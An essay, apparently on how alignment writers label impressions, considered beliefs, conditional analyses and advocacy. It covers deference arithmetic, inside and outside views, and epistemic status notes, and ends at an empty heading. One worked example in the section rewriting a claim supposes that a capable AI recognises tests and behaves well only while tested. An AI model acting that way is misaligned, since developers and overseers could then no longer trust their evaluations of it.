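# Separating inside views, all-things-considered beliefs and advocacy in alignment writing

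## The kinds of claim an alignment essay can make

AI alignment is the field that aims to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Its central disputes concern systems more capable than today's and outcomes that nobody can yet observe, such as a global catastrophe, so much of its literature consists of essays in which an author reasons towards a judgement. An author may report where her own reasoning leads, or what she believes after also weighing other people's views. She may also work out what would follow from certain assumptions, or want to persuade readers to act. Influential essays often mix these, and writers in and around the field have proposed conventions for telling readers which is which. The proposals also cover the author's confidence, her stake in the matter and the effect she hopes the essay will have.

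In most sciences, journals do part of this sorting. Editors label opinion pieces as opinion, referees object when a conclusion outruns its support, and authors sign a form declaring who pays them. Much alignment argument skips all of these checks because it first appears on blogs and forums. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 full-length preprints, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a discussion site with restricted membership) and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. That is nearly five informal pieces for every preprint, and even preprints are released without waiting for referees. The count is four years old and gives a short note the same weight as a long argument, so it is better evidence of where people publish than of where the important work appears.

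Speed is one reason for the habit. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a feature on how the field publishes, Marius Hobbhahn of the non-profit Apollo Research complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, listed some less flattering reasons. Researchers outside universities tended to tell him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy.

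The forums offer quick and detailed discussion, but regular expert scrutiny is scarcer. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal now starting up, call forum feedback extremely uneven and say that deep expert review often reaches only the most popular work. Their journal will fill part of the gap. Authors must give each caveat a prominence that matches its seriousness, in the abstract if necessary, and a referee will write a second public abstract for every accepted paper, covering its strengths and weaknesses. But the founders also said that an academic venue should not assess papers by what they contribute to a political agenda. The editors will reject, without review, agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to take papers on AI governance. An essay that argues first for a probability of catastrophe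 and then for a treaty will probably still appear on a forum or a personal website, where its author decides how to label its claims.

People who write alignment essays often have other roles too. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that runs web forums, gives career advice, makes forecasts, does research and advocates policy, and that mixes its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. This description may not fit every author, but some individuals do combine several roles. Paul Christiano originated the method of training AI systems on human feedback while at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has also headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Transformer, people in the field generally handle their overlapping ties in good faith, but the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest.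 Because of this overlap, readers also cannot tell from the byline whether an author is writing as a researcher, a strategist or a campaigner.

### One author, four claims

Suppose Ruth writes a post about the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century. Her own reasoning leads her to 40%, but after weighing the views of other experts, she believes 20%. She also builds a model that assumes no new regulation, which gives 60%. She ends by saying that governments must act now. These statements are consistent, but a reader who saw them without labels could easily think Ruth had contradicted herself.

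The 40% is Ruth's independent impression, which is what she would believe if she gave no weight to the bare fact that others believe something else. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a belief formed without deference. Deferring here means moving towards another person's belief because they hold it, whatever their reasons. The 40% should therefore change if a colleague points out a hole in Ruth's argument, but not if he only mentions that he would say 5%. Philosophers call a closely related state inclination. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, a person learns that most experts reject her judgement and concludes that they are probably right, but she is still "inclined" towards the judgement because it goes on seeming right to her.

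The line between an impression and a belief is blurrier than the definition suggests. In an objection recorded in the EA Forum entry, Robin Hanson asked whether a fact he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia belonged to his impression or to his belief. Ruth has the same problem, since she takes other people's word for the results of the experiments she relies on. One workable reading is that her impression can include evidence she takes on trust, but not other people's conclusions about the question itself.

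Ruth's 20% is her all-things-considered belief, which also takes in other people's judgements and the chance that her own reasoning is wrong. No agreed formula leads from one number to the other. One simple method is a weighted average. If the other experts average 15%, and Ruth gives their view four times the weight of her own, she gets

(0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 20%.

This is the number she should use if she has to place a bet or choose a career.

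The 60% belongs to a conditional analysis, a piece of work that follows stated assumptions to their consequences. An author can publish one without fully accepting the assumptions. To connect it with her other figures, Ruth has to say how likely the assumption is. If by her own reasoning she gives a probability of 0.6 to there being no new regulation, and puts the risk at 10% should regulation come, then

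(0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 40%,

which is her independent impression again. The sum only works if she trusts the model. Had she built it to explore somebody else's premises, the 60% would not be her estimate of anything.

"Governments must act now" is advocacy, which is writing meant to bring readers to a belief or action the author has already settled on. An advocate can be entirely sincere, but she picks her material for its effect on the reader, so an essay full of good arguments for regulation is weak evidence that there are few arguments against it. The slogan also doesn't imply any particular level of risk. One writer might think a 5% risk is ample reason to regulate, while another who put the risk at 90% but thought regulation useless would not write the sentence.

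Confusing these claims shifts a reader's beliefs in predictable directions. Someone who takes the 40% for Ruth's considered belief will think that she is twice as worried as she is and that the other experts didn't change her mind, when she has adjusted her estimate most of the way towards theirs. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A reader who takes the 20% for an independent impression may combine it with the same experts' views, using the same weights, and get (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 16%. This counts the experts twice and lowers his estimate by four percentage points without any new evidence.

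Readers who take Ruth's 60% as a forecast will think her considered belief is three times what it is, because they are treating the absence of regulation as certain. They may also wrongly conclude later that she was mistaken. If governments regulate and the century passes quietly, the assumption behind the 60% will have failed, so that outcome will not count against it. Readers can also mistake a conditional analysis for a campaign document, as some did with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

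Advocacy can mislead readers in two ways. A reader who hears the urgency in Ruth's last line may infer that she thinks catastrophe more likely than not, and count her among the experts with high estimates. Another, who knows that she campaigns, may dismiss the 40% as advocacy, even if she reached it before she had any policy in mind. The second reader's reaction is reasonable, because the post doesn't label its claims and he has only her reputation to go on.

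### Inside views and independent impressions

Alignment writers often say "my inside view" when they mean an independent impression, but the older distinction between inside and outside views is about how a person reasons.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who drew that distinction with Amos Tversky, tells the story behind it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a book excerpt. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, clustering around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years or taken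 more than ten. The team completed the book eight years later.

The members took the inside view when they estimated two years, judging from their own plan, their progress and the chapters they already had. Fox's figures supplied the outside view, which sets aside the details of the case and starts from the base rate in a class of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), an early paper on the subject, Kahneman and Lovallo traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. The textbook example illustrates this more than it proves it, since Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. He claims only that, with a properly chosen reference class, the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies.

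Nobody in the story deferred to anybody while making the first round of estimates, since each member wrote alone. Fox is the instructive case. His own written guess had sat comfortably within the optimistic consensus, and minutes later he produced the base rates from his own memory. Had he turned those into a fresh forecast for the team, he would have held two independent impressions in one afternoon, by two methods, and still without giving any weight to his colleagues' opinions. Deference is likewise compatible with either method, which leaves Ruth with four routes to a number:

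| | Without deference | With deference |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | Ruth works through how a company would train and supervise an advanced system, and where that could fail. | Ruth moves towards the estimate of a colleague who has studied such systems closely, although she has not followed his argument. |
| Base rates | Ruth starts from how often earlier dangerous technologies led to disaster. | Ruth takes over a forecaster's base-rate estimate because the forecaster has a good record. |

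In practice, people use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely than the terms were first defined. *Inside Outside View*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment discussion takes place, gives the original definitions and says the meaning may have expanded beyond them. People now use "outside view" for extrapolating a trend, trusting an expert survey, or feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. "Inside view" can mean having any model at all. Even careful work uses the terms loosely. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts to answer from their own models without deferring to others, and described this as asking for their inside views. An expert could have done this using only base rates, which count as an outside view under the original definitions.

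The slip matters because the two distinctions require different corrections. When Ruth writes "on my inside view, 40%", she may mean that she has ignored base rates, in which case a reader should look for a suitable class of past cases, or that she has ignored her peers, in which case he should look at what other experts think. The expert opinions may well be easier to find. Fox could compare one textbook team with others, but nobody has a record of earlier advanced AI systems to count. Two people who both favour the outside view can therefore reach very different numbers, because one may count past technologies that people feared while the other counts species that met a more capable competitor. Most of their dispute is then about which comparison fits, and calling either result "the outside view" hides that choice.

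### The proposed norms

Four norms have grown out of these difficulties. A writer can follow one without following the others. For example, Ruth could carefully label her 40% as an impression and never mention that a campaign group pays her salary.

- Say which kind of claim a statement is. Ruth would write "40% by my own reasoning, 20% once I take other experts into account", and would repeat the assumption of no new regulation wherever the 60% appears.
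- State confidence. Many forum authors open with an epistemic status, a short note on how sure they are and what the claims rest on. A more demanding version is reasoning transparency, which means writing so that a reader can see which considerations carry the conclusion, how confident the author is, and on what support.
- Disclose interests, meaning any financial, career, personal or ideological stake that could bias the piece. Transformer did so in its feature on the field's insularity, where it told readers that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work and one of the article's subjects, is also the outlet's own primary funder.
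- Disclose aims. If Ruth hopes that her post will help to bring about regulation, and that hope shaped what she wrote or left out, she has a strategic aim and would tell her readers so.

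## The case for reporting impressions and considered beliefs separately

In April 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the group blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion people hold before they take everyone else's into account. Hal Finney replied the same day with a post, *Naming beliefs*, asking readers to suggest one. Finney (2008) thought this kind of belief was arguably more helpful to know than the one they reach afterwards, both for people who generally adopt the majority's view and for people who don't.

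According to the EA Forum entry on the term, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, then proposed "independent impression", and Anna Salamon supported him. The other candidates included "uncorrected impression" and "independent belief", and none clearly won. A year later, Salamon and Steve Rayhawk suggested on LessWrong that people explicitly separate their impressions from their beliefs. They defined impressions strictly, as resting only on evidence a person has verified for herself. Hanson was replying to this version when he asked about the encyclopedia.

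Few people used the idea again until September 2017, when Katja Grace's *Impression track records* (2017) gave a looser definition and a use for it. Suppose a friend tells Grace about a new project that sounds hopeless to her, but several other friends who do similar work are excited about it. Her impression is that the project is unpromising, but her belief, which is what she would bet on, is that it will probably succeed. Grace thought it might be worth keeping separate track records for the two, because forming a good judgement and combining everyone's judgements well may be different skills. People keep track records to learn how much weight a source deserves, and a record of someone's considered beliefs mixes their own judgement with the judgement of the people they listened to.

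*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person's credence in a claim (the probability they give it) should depend almost entirely on the views of people at least as well placed to judge. On this view, their own conviction should count for no more than one additional peer's. But if everyone deferred this way and published only the resulting credences, the opinions available to defer to would increasingly be copies of one another. Lewis therefore distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". He might say that his credence in a claim is 0.8 by his lights, but that his actual credence, all things considered, is 0.6.

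### The norms of 2021

In September 2021 Michael Aird gathered the terms and the habits into one short post, so that he could link to it whenever he reported an impression or asked for somebody else's. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, claims no originality. He presents the norms as things that he tries to do and that he thinks others would do well to adopt:

- keep track of his own independent impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs;
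- feel comfortable reporting his independent impression, even when he knows it differs from the impressions of people with more expertise in the topic;
- be clear about whether, in a given moment, he is reporting his independent impression or his all-things-considered belief.

When he makes decisions, on the other hand, he tries always to use the all-things-considered belief.

In his own example, his impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia could plausibly be more likely than extinction, and that such risks deserve more attention than they get. Few people who have thought hard about existential risk seem to agree, so his considered belief is closer to what the rest think, and he plans his research and career around that belief. He still sometimes reports the impression, because otherwise views in the communities he belongs to might become too certain and too uniform.

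These norms are easy to meet, since a writer can satisfy them with a single number as long as she labels it. They also don't specify how much anyone should defer, so both Lewis and someone who almost never defers could follow them.

### Counting one opinion several times

The main argument for the norms is arithmetical. Suppose five people consider the chance of some catastrophe. One of them, Anna, arrives at 60% by her own reasoning, and the other four each arrive at 10%. The mean of the five impressions is

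(60% + 4 × 10%) / 5 = 20%.

The four then hear Anna's number, decide that she may have seen something they missed, and move halfway towards her, to 35%. Anna doesn't move. A reader who collects the five reports and averages them gets

(60% + 4 × 35%) / 5 = 40%.

His estimate is twice the mean impression, although nobody has found any new evidence. Each person who reported 35% gave equal weight to their own judgement and Anna's. Anna's view therefore makes up 60% of the average, 20% through her own report and 40% through everybody else's. The others' views make up 10% each.

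The four did nothing wrong by moving halfway towards Anna's view, which may have been sensible if she is better informed. In that case the reader may also want to give her extra weight, but he should choose that weight himself. Here he has given her three times an equal share without knowing it.

To undo this, he would need to know who moved, towards whom, and by how much. If someone reports *r* after moving a fraction *d* of the way towards another person's view *t*, her impression was

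(*r* − *d* × *t*) / (1 − *d*).

Here that is (35% − 0.5 × 60%) / 0.5 = 10%. The result depends heavily on *d*. A reader who guessed that the four had moved only three tenths of the way would calculate impressions of about 24% and a mean of about 31%. If they had moved all the way to 60%, no formula could recover what they originally thought. The reader also can't tell from the reports alone that anything is wrong, because five people who had never spoken could also say 60% once and 35% four times, and then 40% would be the right mean.

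The average is wrong here because the deference is uneven. If all five, including Anna, had moved halfway towards the group's mean of 20%, they would have reported one 40% and four 15%s, which still average 20%. The reader would then have the right mean but would underestimate the disagreement, because the reports would range from 15% to 40% while the impressions ranged from 10% to 60%.

Lewis gives a smaller example with the same structure. Adam has a credence of 0.8 that a tree is an oak. Beatrice started at 0.4 but has moved halfway towards Adam, to 0.6. Charlie's own view is also 0.4. If he averages the three impressions, he gets about 0.53. If he averages his own view with what Adam and Beatrice now report, 0.8 and 0.6, he gets 0.6, because Adam's impression now has one and a half times as much weight. Adam can make a similar mistake on his own. If he settles on 0.6 and then raises it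 because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, as they were already part of his 0.8.

*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a medical case in which the humbler expert loses influence. Two equally reliable doctors reach opposite diagnoses. After they compare notes, one suspends judgement and the other keeps her view, as each always does when they disagree. A patient who hears one "I don't know" and one firm opinion will probably go with the firm opinion. If he had asked each doctor what she thought before they spoke to each other, he would have known that their original judgements were evenly matched.

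In alignment, people worry about this most with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report timelines have formed an independent impression of them. They may therefore be updating on each other's views as if these were independent, when all the knowledge comes from about ten people, and this would make them overconfident. Clarke's figure of ten was an illustration, not a count, so the post doesn't show how large the risk is. But the advice in its title would give readers most of what they need to apply the formula above, particularly if people also said how far deferring had moved their forecasts.

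### What a novice's considered belief hides

The norms have a second justification, which applies even if nobody ever averages anything. Imagine a graduate student who is new to a question on which the experts say 10%. He finds what looks like a hole in the standard argument, and by his own reasoning the answer is 50%. He also knows that novices who think they have found a hole are usually wrong, so he gives his own view a weight of one twentieth:

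(0.05 × 50%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 12%.

This may be an excellent belief for him to hold, but it is a poor one to report on its own. Anyone who hears "12%" will assume he roughly agrees with the experts, and nobody will examine the step he doubts. If he says "50% by my own reasoning, and here is the step I don't accept", an expert can check that step.

Lewis recommends much the same test. Anyone who believes they have evidence that the experts lack should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. He expects most such people to be disappointed, because the experts often know the point already and think it weak. But he also sees that universal deference would be free-riding. If everyone only worked out whom to trust, nobody would find new evidence or correct the experts' mistakes. A person who keeps two credences can argue hard for an unpopular view while admitting that it is probably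 wrong.

People are unlikely to report their impressions separately without encouragement. As Grace points out, someone whose impression differs from her belief suspects that the impression is mistaken, so she expects to look worse if she reports it. The norm that people should feel comfortable doing so is meant to counter this embarrassment.

If people keep their own impressions to themselves, the group can fall into an information cascade, in which people defer to early opinions and don't share later evidence. Suppose the first two people to speak say that a safety technique works. The third has weak evidence that it fails, but she reasonably judges that two opinions outweigh it, so she says that it works too. The fourth hears three endorsements. A hundred people could endorse the technique because of the first two opinions, even if most of them privately had some evidence against it.

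Information cascades are still a concern. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), a LessWrong post, accepts that people have to defer on most questions, from whether to floss to how feasible safe artificial general intelligence is, because nobody has time to study them all. But it lists cascades among the dangers of deferring, along with correlated failures and the false impression that a question is settled.

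Experts have limited time, though, and a bare "50%" from a stranger is worth very little of it. The student helps them by saying which step he rejects. This second argument therefore supports publishing the reasons behind an impression more strongly than it supports publishing the number.

### Arguing from how things seem

Philosophers have made a parallel argument that a group of inquirers can do better when its members speak from their inclinations. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, five players on a logic team each work through a problem and vote for one of two answers, and the team scores if the majority is right. Ash reaches one answer, then peeks at the sheet of her star teammate, Violet, and sees the other. She should now think Violet is probably right. But suppose Violet solves 90% of problems, the other four solve 75% each, and their errors are independent. The team is right about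 93% of the time if everyone votes for her own answer, but only 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet, because the team then has in effect only one vote.

The paper concludes that Ash should vote for her own answer. On these figures, though, the team scores about 93% whether or not Ash alone copies Violet. If a second player also copies, Violet controls three of the five votes and the team can do no better than she does. So each player could truthfully say that her copying would be harmless if nobody else did it. Copying is the better policy if Violet is far more reliable than the rest, say 99% against 60%, or if Ash tends to fail on the same problems as Violet.

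The paper applies a similar idea to philosophical argument. Its author leans towards one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Many philosophers the author respects prefer the other answer, and the author would probably bet on theirs, but keeps defending the first because it still seems right. Philosophers already seem to follow a related rule. Most of them think that free will is compatible with determinism, but a paper that defended this view by citing its popularity would be unacceptable. According to the paper, a philosophical argument is supposed to make its conclusion seem right to the reader, and citing how many philosophers agree can't do that.

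The same holds for much alignment writing. If Ruth argues for 20%, she has to argue partly from other people's opinions, which her readers could look up for themselves. Only she can give them the reasoning behind her 40%.

Considered beliefs can also hide a disagreement that is still worth having. In another of the paper's cases, Ash and an equally able friend, Jet, reach opposite answers, learn of the conflict, and both move to 50%. They now appear to agree, but Jet's reasoning still contains a mistake. If he came to think that Ash had only guessed, he would return to his wrong answer. If both had reported their impressions, someone could have looked for the mistake.

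### Can people strip out deference?

Reporting impressions and considered beliefs separately assumes that people can tell what they would think if they ignored other people's opinions. One commenter on Aird's post wondered whether the two would bleed into each other, and another said they are hard to keep apart for long because evidence from peers will almost certainly influence an independent belief. A commenter on Grace's post described how you can start at 20%, guess that the other person will say 60%, and move to 40% before anyone has spoken. Even the 20% includes estimates you picked up from other people on related questions. These accounts are plausible, but they come from experience rather than measurement.

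*Six Roles for Inclination* tests whether a judgement is someone's own by asking what it now rests on, regardless of what prompted it. If Violet's disagreement leads Ash to recheck her work and find a slip, Ash's new answer is her own, because she could justify it without mentioning Violet. But if Violet's disagreement is Ash's only reason for deciding that she must have misremembered the meaning of "tautology", Ash should set that change aside when she reports her inclination.

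Separating one's own impression from other people's views is much easier with a logic problem than with a forecast about AI. Someone who has spent two years among colleagues who expect very rapid progress will have absorbed both their arguments and their sense of which objections deserve an answer. She probably can't say how much of their view she would accept on the arguments alone.

An impression can be useful even if other people's views have influenced it. Suppose Anna's four colleagues try to report their impressions but unknowingly move a fifth of the way towards her view. They each say 20%, and the reader's average, including Anna's figure, is 28%. Fully independent impressions would have given him 20%, so 28% is too high, but it is much closer than the 40% he gets from their considered beliefs.

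A harder problem, which correct labelling won't solve, is that impressions can depend on each other even when nobody defers. Two researchers who learned the field from the same few essays may give the same number for the same mistaken reason. If Clarke's suspicion about the ten people is even roughly right, a hundred impressions of AI timelines contain far less information than a hundred separate investigations would.

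In some cases people shouldn't set testimony aside at all. The final example in *Six Roles for Inclination* is a historian who wants to know whether a long-dead figure held a certain view. The figure's contemporaries thought he did, and since they may have talked to him, it would be odd to exclude their opinion. An engineer inside an AI company can be in a similar position to those contemporaries. Her opinion that a system is dangerous may reflect tests she isn't free to describe, so an outsider who leaves it out of his impression ignores evidence.

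### Two numbers and an outside audience

Even insiders find these terms confusing. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader said that "impression" made him think of a gut reaction, and another took it to cover vague remarks such as "he seemed nice". A third asked whether a "belief" was the socially adjusted excuse for what one really thinks, and Grace had to explain her terms again. Journalists are unlikely to understand the terms better, so a writer who gives two numbers should say in plain words what each one is.

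Press misreporting is weak evidence against publishing two forecasts, because reporters can misreport a single forecast too. The press has misreported forecasts from this field. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has given his model's forecast and his personal one separately, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about its timelines.

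Lewis and Aird disagree about which number an author should publish if there is only one. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to others, because they can combine it with further opinions, and that the considered belief is mostly for private use. When a commenter described the distinction as one between beliefs to report and beliefs to act on, Aird objected that the right one to report depends on the context. He wants people to be willing to give either and to say which it is. Aird's position seems better for essays that reach outsiders. A forecaster collecting opinions needs Ruth's 40%, because he will do the weighing himself. A government adviser who reads only one essay on the subject will probably treat its number as the answer, so he is better off with her 20%.

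A considered belief is more useful to readers if the writer also says whose opinions went into it. In the comments on Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader said AI researchers' arguments on AI risk had barely moved him, and suggested that he should stop counting the researchers as peers on the question. Lewis replied that people who demote everyone who disagrees with them do predictably worse, and that it is better to move towards the sceptics. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought nobody can decide who counts as a peer without first understanding a good deal of the argument. The choice of peers can matter more than the writer's own reasoning. Suppose two writers both have an impression of 40% and give their peers half the weight. If one counts a group that averages 5% and the other a group that averages 50%, they will report 22.5% and 45%.

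### Which number should guide action?

Aird acts on his considered belief, and the economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, would do the same. Sumner argues for his own models of the economy because he thinks this nudges the profession towards the truth, but he says that if he were dictator, he should implement the consensus policy. One of Lewis's commenters found this deeply strange, and said that if Sumner sees no objective reason to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's, he shouldn't believe it. Lewis answered that, on his reading, Sumner doesn't have to believe it. Sumner's impression favours his own theory, but he would bet on something in between, and he argues from his impression so that other people can take it into account.

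Careers are less straightforward. A commenter on Aird's post argued that people should choose their research and jobs by their impressions. That would spread the community's effort across many views, whereas people who share a considered belief might all prepare for the most likely scenario. People also understand their own impressions in more detail, so someone who acts on a borrowed view may later discover that it never supported what she did. Work that makes sense to a person may also motivate her more.

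Aird accepted the points about understanding and motivation, which he had left out to keep the post short, but only partly accepted the one about spreading effort. Suppose Alice thinks X matters most and Bob thinks Y does, but each trusts the other's judgement and Alice is much better suited to Y. Both may then prefer that Alice does Y and Bob does X. Aird also thought it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression on every question relevant to their career. The community could instead keep track of its uncertainty and divide its effort deliberately, as an investor does with a portfolio. The commenter replied that this works only if people can see where the effort is already going.

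Separating an approach's chance of working from the value of one more person working on it resolves much of this dispute. Suppose a researcher's considered belief is that a neglected approach has a 10% chance of success and a popular one has a 50% chance. If two people are working on the neglected approach and five hundred on the popular one, she may well do more good by working on the neglected one. She can reach that conclusion from her considered beliefs alone.

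Lewis defends dissenting research on similar grounds. Most of the dissenters will be wrong, but together they have a good chance of finding something. However, he thinks it may be psychologically impossible for most people to spend a career on an idea they expect to fail, and that those who do groundbreaking research may generally have to be overconfident. An overconfident author could follow Aird's norms in good faith and still report her impression as her considered belief, because she would give the same number for both.

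## The case for stating confidence, and the view that checkable argument matters more

A reader who knows that Ruth's 40% is her own impression still doesn't know whether she spent two years on it or an afternoon. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, wrote guidance on supplying that information for Open Philanthropy, the funder now known as Coefficient Giving. He starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis, which is how far it should change his mind. To answer it, the reader needs to know how confident the author is in each major claim, what she thinks supports it, which shortcuts she took and whether she has presented the evidence fairly. Muehlhauser has three main recommendations:

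- open with a summary of the key conclusions, with a link from each to the section that argues for it;
- indicate throughout which considerations matter most to those conclusions;
- indicate throughout how confident you are in the major claims, and what support you have for them.

He admits that he broke the second rule himself in his report on carbohydrates and obesity, which didn't make clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusions most. A critic could have spent a week on the other evidence without addressing his main reason.

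For minor claims, Muehlhauser thinks a phrase such as "seems likely" is enough to show that he puts the probability above 50% and hasn't looked into the matter closely. When a conclusion depends on the claim, a probability or an interval may be worth the effort, because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. One premise of Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk was that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Its staff put the chance at "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and at least 1% with high robustness, so readers could see how far the estimate might fall. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser called his list of about 70 systematic reviews fairly complete. He added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain criteria, a claim anyone could test with a search engine.

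An author's support for a claim can range from careful examination of studies she feels qualified to assess, through skimming and expert opinion, to a vague impression or a source she no longer remembers. Muehlhauser considers all of these usable if she says which one she has.

He credits ordinary scientific papers with methods sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements, but finds that in many, the authors say little about how confident they are in their different claims. Some also cite whole books without page numbers. A phrase like "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which he used about a method of measuring sleep, would rarely appear in a journal.

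Full transparency takes a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks that most analysts shouldn't go so far. Admitting that the reasoning behind a claim isn't fully laid out takes much less work. Open Philanthropy once judged that there was no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoided a certain class of problems. It added in a footnote that its reasoning was hard to summarise and came from reading and many informal conversations, so readers knew that they couldn't check the judgement.

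### One claim, rewritten

Suppose Ruth's post contains this sentence: "We won't be able to tell whether a highly capable AI shares our goals or is only pretending to." Under Muehlhauser's rules she might write:

> I think it is likely (about 70%) that when a company first builds an AI system that can do all the work of its research staff, no test it has will reliably show whether the system shares the company's goals or is only pretending to. My main reason is that a system that can recognise a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. The argument is simple and seems strong to me, but I can't check it on systems that don't exist yet. I have also skimmed about a dozen papers on inspecting a system's internal workings, though I can't assess them well. I would lower my estimate to about 40% if outside teams used those methods to find hidden goals in the most capable systems of the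 day, in most of a series of blind trials. I believed roughly this before I started reading.

The new version is much longer, but an expert on inspection methods now knows where to start, because Ruth has named the evidence that would change her view and admitted that she read it quickly. In an ordinary paper, she might have cited the dozen papers after her original sentence, and readers would have assumed that her belief came from them. The last line of the new version follows Muehlhauser's own practice in a report on consciousness, where he warned readers not to take his four main assumptions for findings, because he had held them before he began.

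### The note at the top of the post

Many forum authors put a shorter version of this information into an epistemic status. The practice goes back at least to the blogger muflax, who wanted to keep old texts online without seeming to endorse them all. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011) explains markers that showed whether the author still believed a page, partly believed it or had never believed it.

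The essayist Gwern, in *About This Website*, says he stole the idea. He replaced most of the markers with eight fixed phrases, running from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". Other tags on his pages show how finished the page is and how important its topic is. The confidence tag shows how well supported the essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These can differ, since an essay can offer little support for something that is very probably true.

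Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex writes his epistemic status notes in free text. Maggie Appleton, who describes such notes on her website, counts him among the earliest well-known bloggers to use them and cites "total conjecture" as one of his statuses.

*Epistemic status* (2022), an explainer on the EA Forum, recommends including the following where they are relevant:

- biases the author might have, such as funding from the organisation she is writing about;
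- the main reasons she believes her conclusion, especially if they aren't obvious from the post;
- her qualifications;
- how much effort she put in, which might be 30 minutes or 40 hours;
- how many people gave feedback, what sort of people they were and what they broadly thought.

A percentage alone covers none of these. The explainer also suggests separate notes for the sections of a long post. This helps because an essay usually makes several claims, and a single figure at the top could refer to any of them. If an argument needs four independent steps and the author is 80% sure of each, she should be only about 41% sure that all four hold.

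Authors differ on whether the note can replace caveats in the text. Gwern's 2026 *Style Guide* asks for "unhedged" prose, with fixed words for probabilities. The EA Forum explainer warns that readers often accept a respected author's conclusions despite the disclaimer at the top, and advises very uncertain authors to repeat their doubts in the body. The explainer's advice seems safer for alignment essays, which people often quote a paragraph at a time. Ruth needn't hedge every sentence, but she should repeat the caveat beside any claim others are likely to quote.

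### Fixed options or free text

Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed adding an epistemic status note to LessWrong's form for new posts. Authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", or leave the field empty, and could add a comment in their own words. A commenter called quanticle supported the plan only if authors had to choose from a fixed list. The notes were meant to let readers compare authors' confidence quickly, quanticle argued, but writers mostly used them to look witty and subversive. "Most of the time, I ignore them," quanticle wrote. The examples in the EA Forum explainer include "Divine revelation", and *Epistemic status: poetry*, on LessWrong, is a poem made of such notes.

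Another commenter, Said Achmiz, objected that free-text notes depend on a shared culture. He had been reading the community's work since before LessWrong existed and still often lacked the context to interpret it. He thought relying on shared context was fine for a tight-knit, insular group, but not for writing meant to contribute to public debate. A reader called Slider had found the notes so confusing that he felt unable to take part.

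Even a perfectly clear note might backfire. On the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein asked what happens when an author puts "60%" above thousands of words of very aggressive argument. Readers may become more careful, or they may decide that anyone so self-critical deserves their full trust. Klein was raising a worry and had no data on how readers react. Still, the objections are serious when taken together, because outsiders, who know least about the author and most need the warning, find the notes hardest to understand, and readers who do understand them may become less critical.

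On the other side, Adam Zerner argued that readers can learn a lot from even a casual note. If an author writes only "Casual", she probably did little research and isn't very sure of her ideas, since otherwise she would have said more. Vladimir Nesov compared fixed options to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. Quanticle replied that the lost nuance is a drawback for the writer but helps the reader compare and filter posts.

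Fixed options only make posts comparable if authors mean the same thing by them. When a commenter asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, he said he hadn't. Another commenter listed about half a dozen uses the notes already had, including legal disclaimers and warnings about heavy mathematics. Raemon agreed that witty notes were becoming more common and that the site should discourage them, but thought a single list had too many drawbacks. Quanticle eventually offered to accept about 140 characters of free text if authors chose a category first.

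That compromise would suit alignment essays fairly well. Newcomers could understand the category, and the author could use the free text to explain anything a menu wouldn't cover, such as a forecast that depends on an untested model.

### Publishing what one isn't sure of

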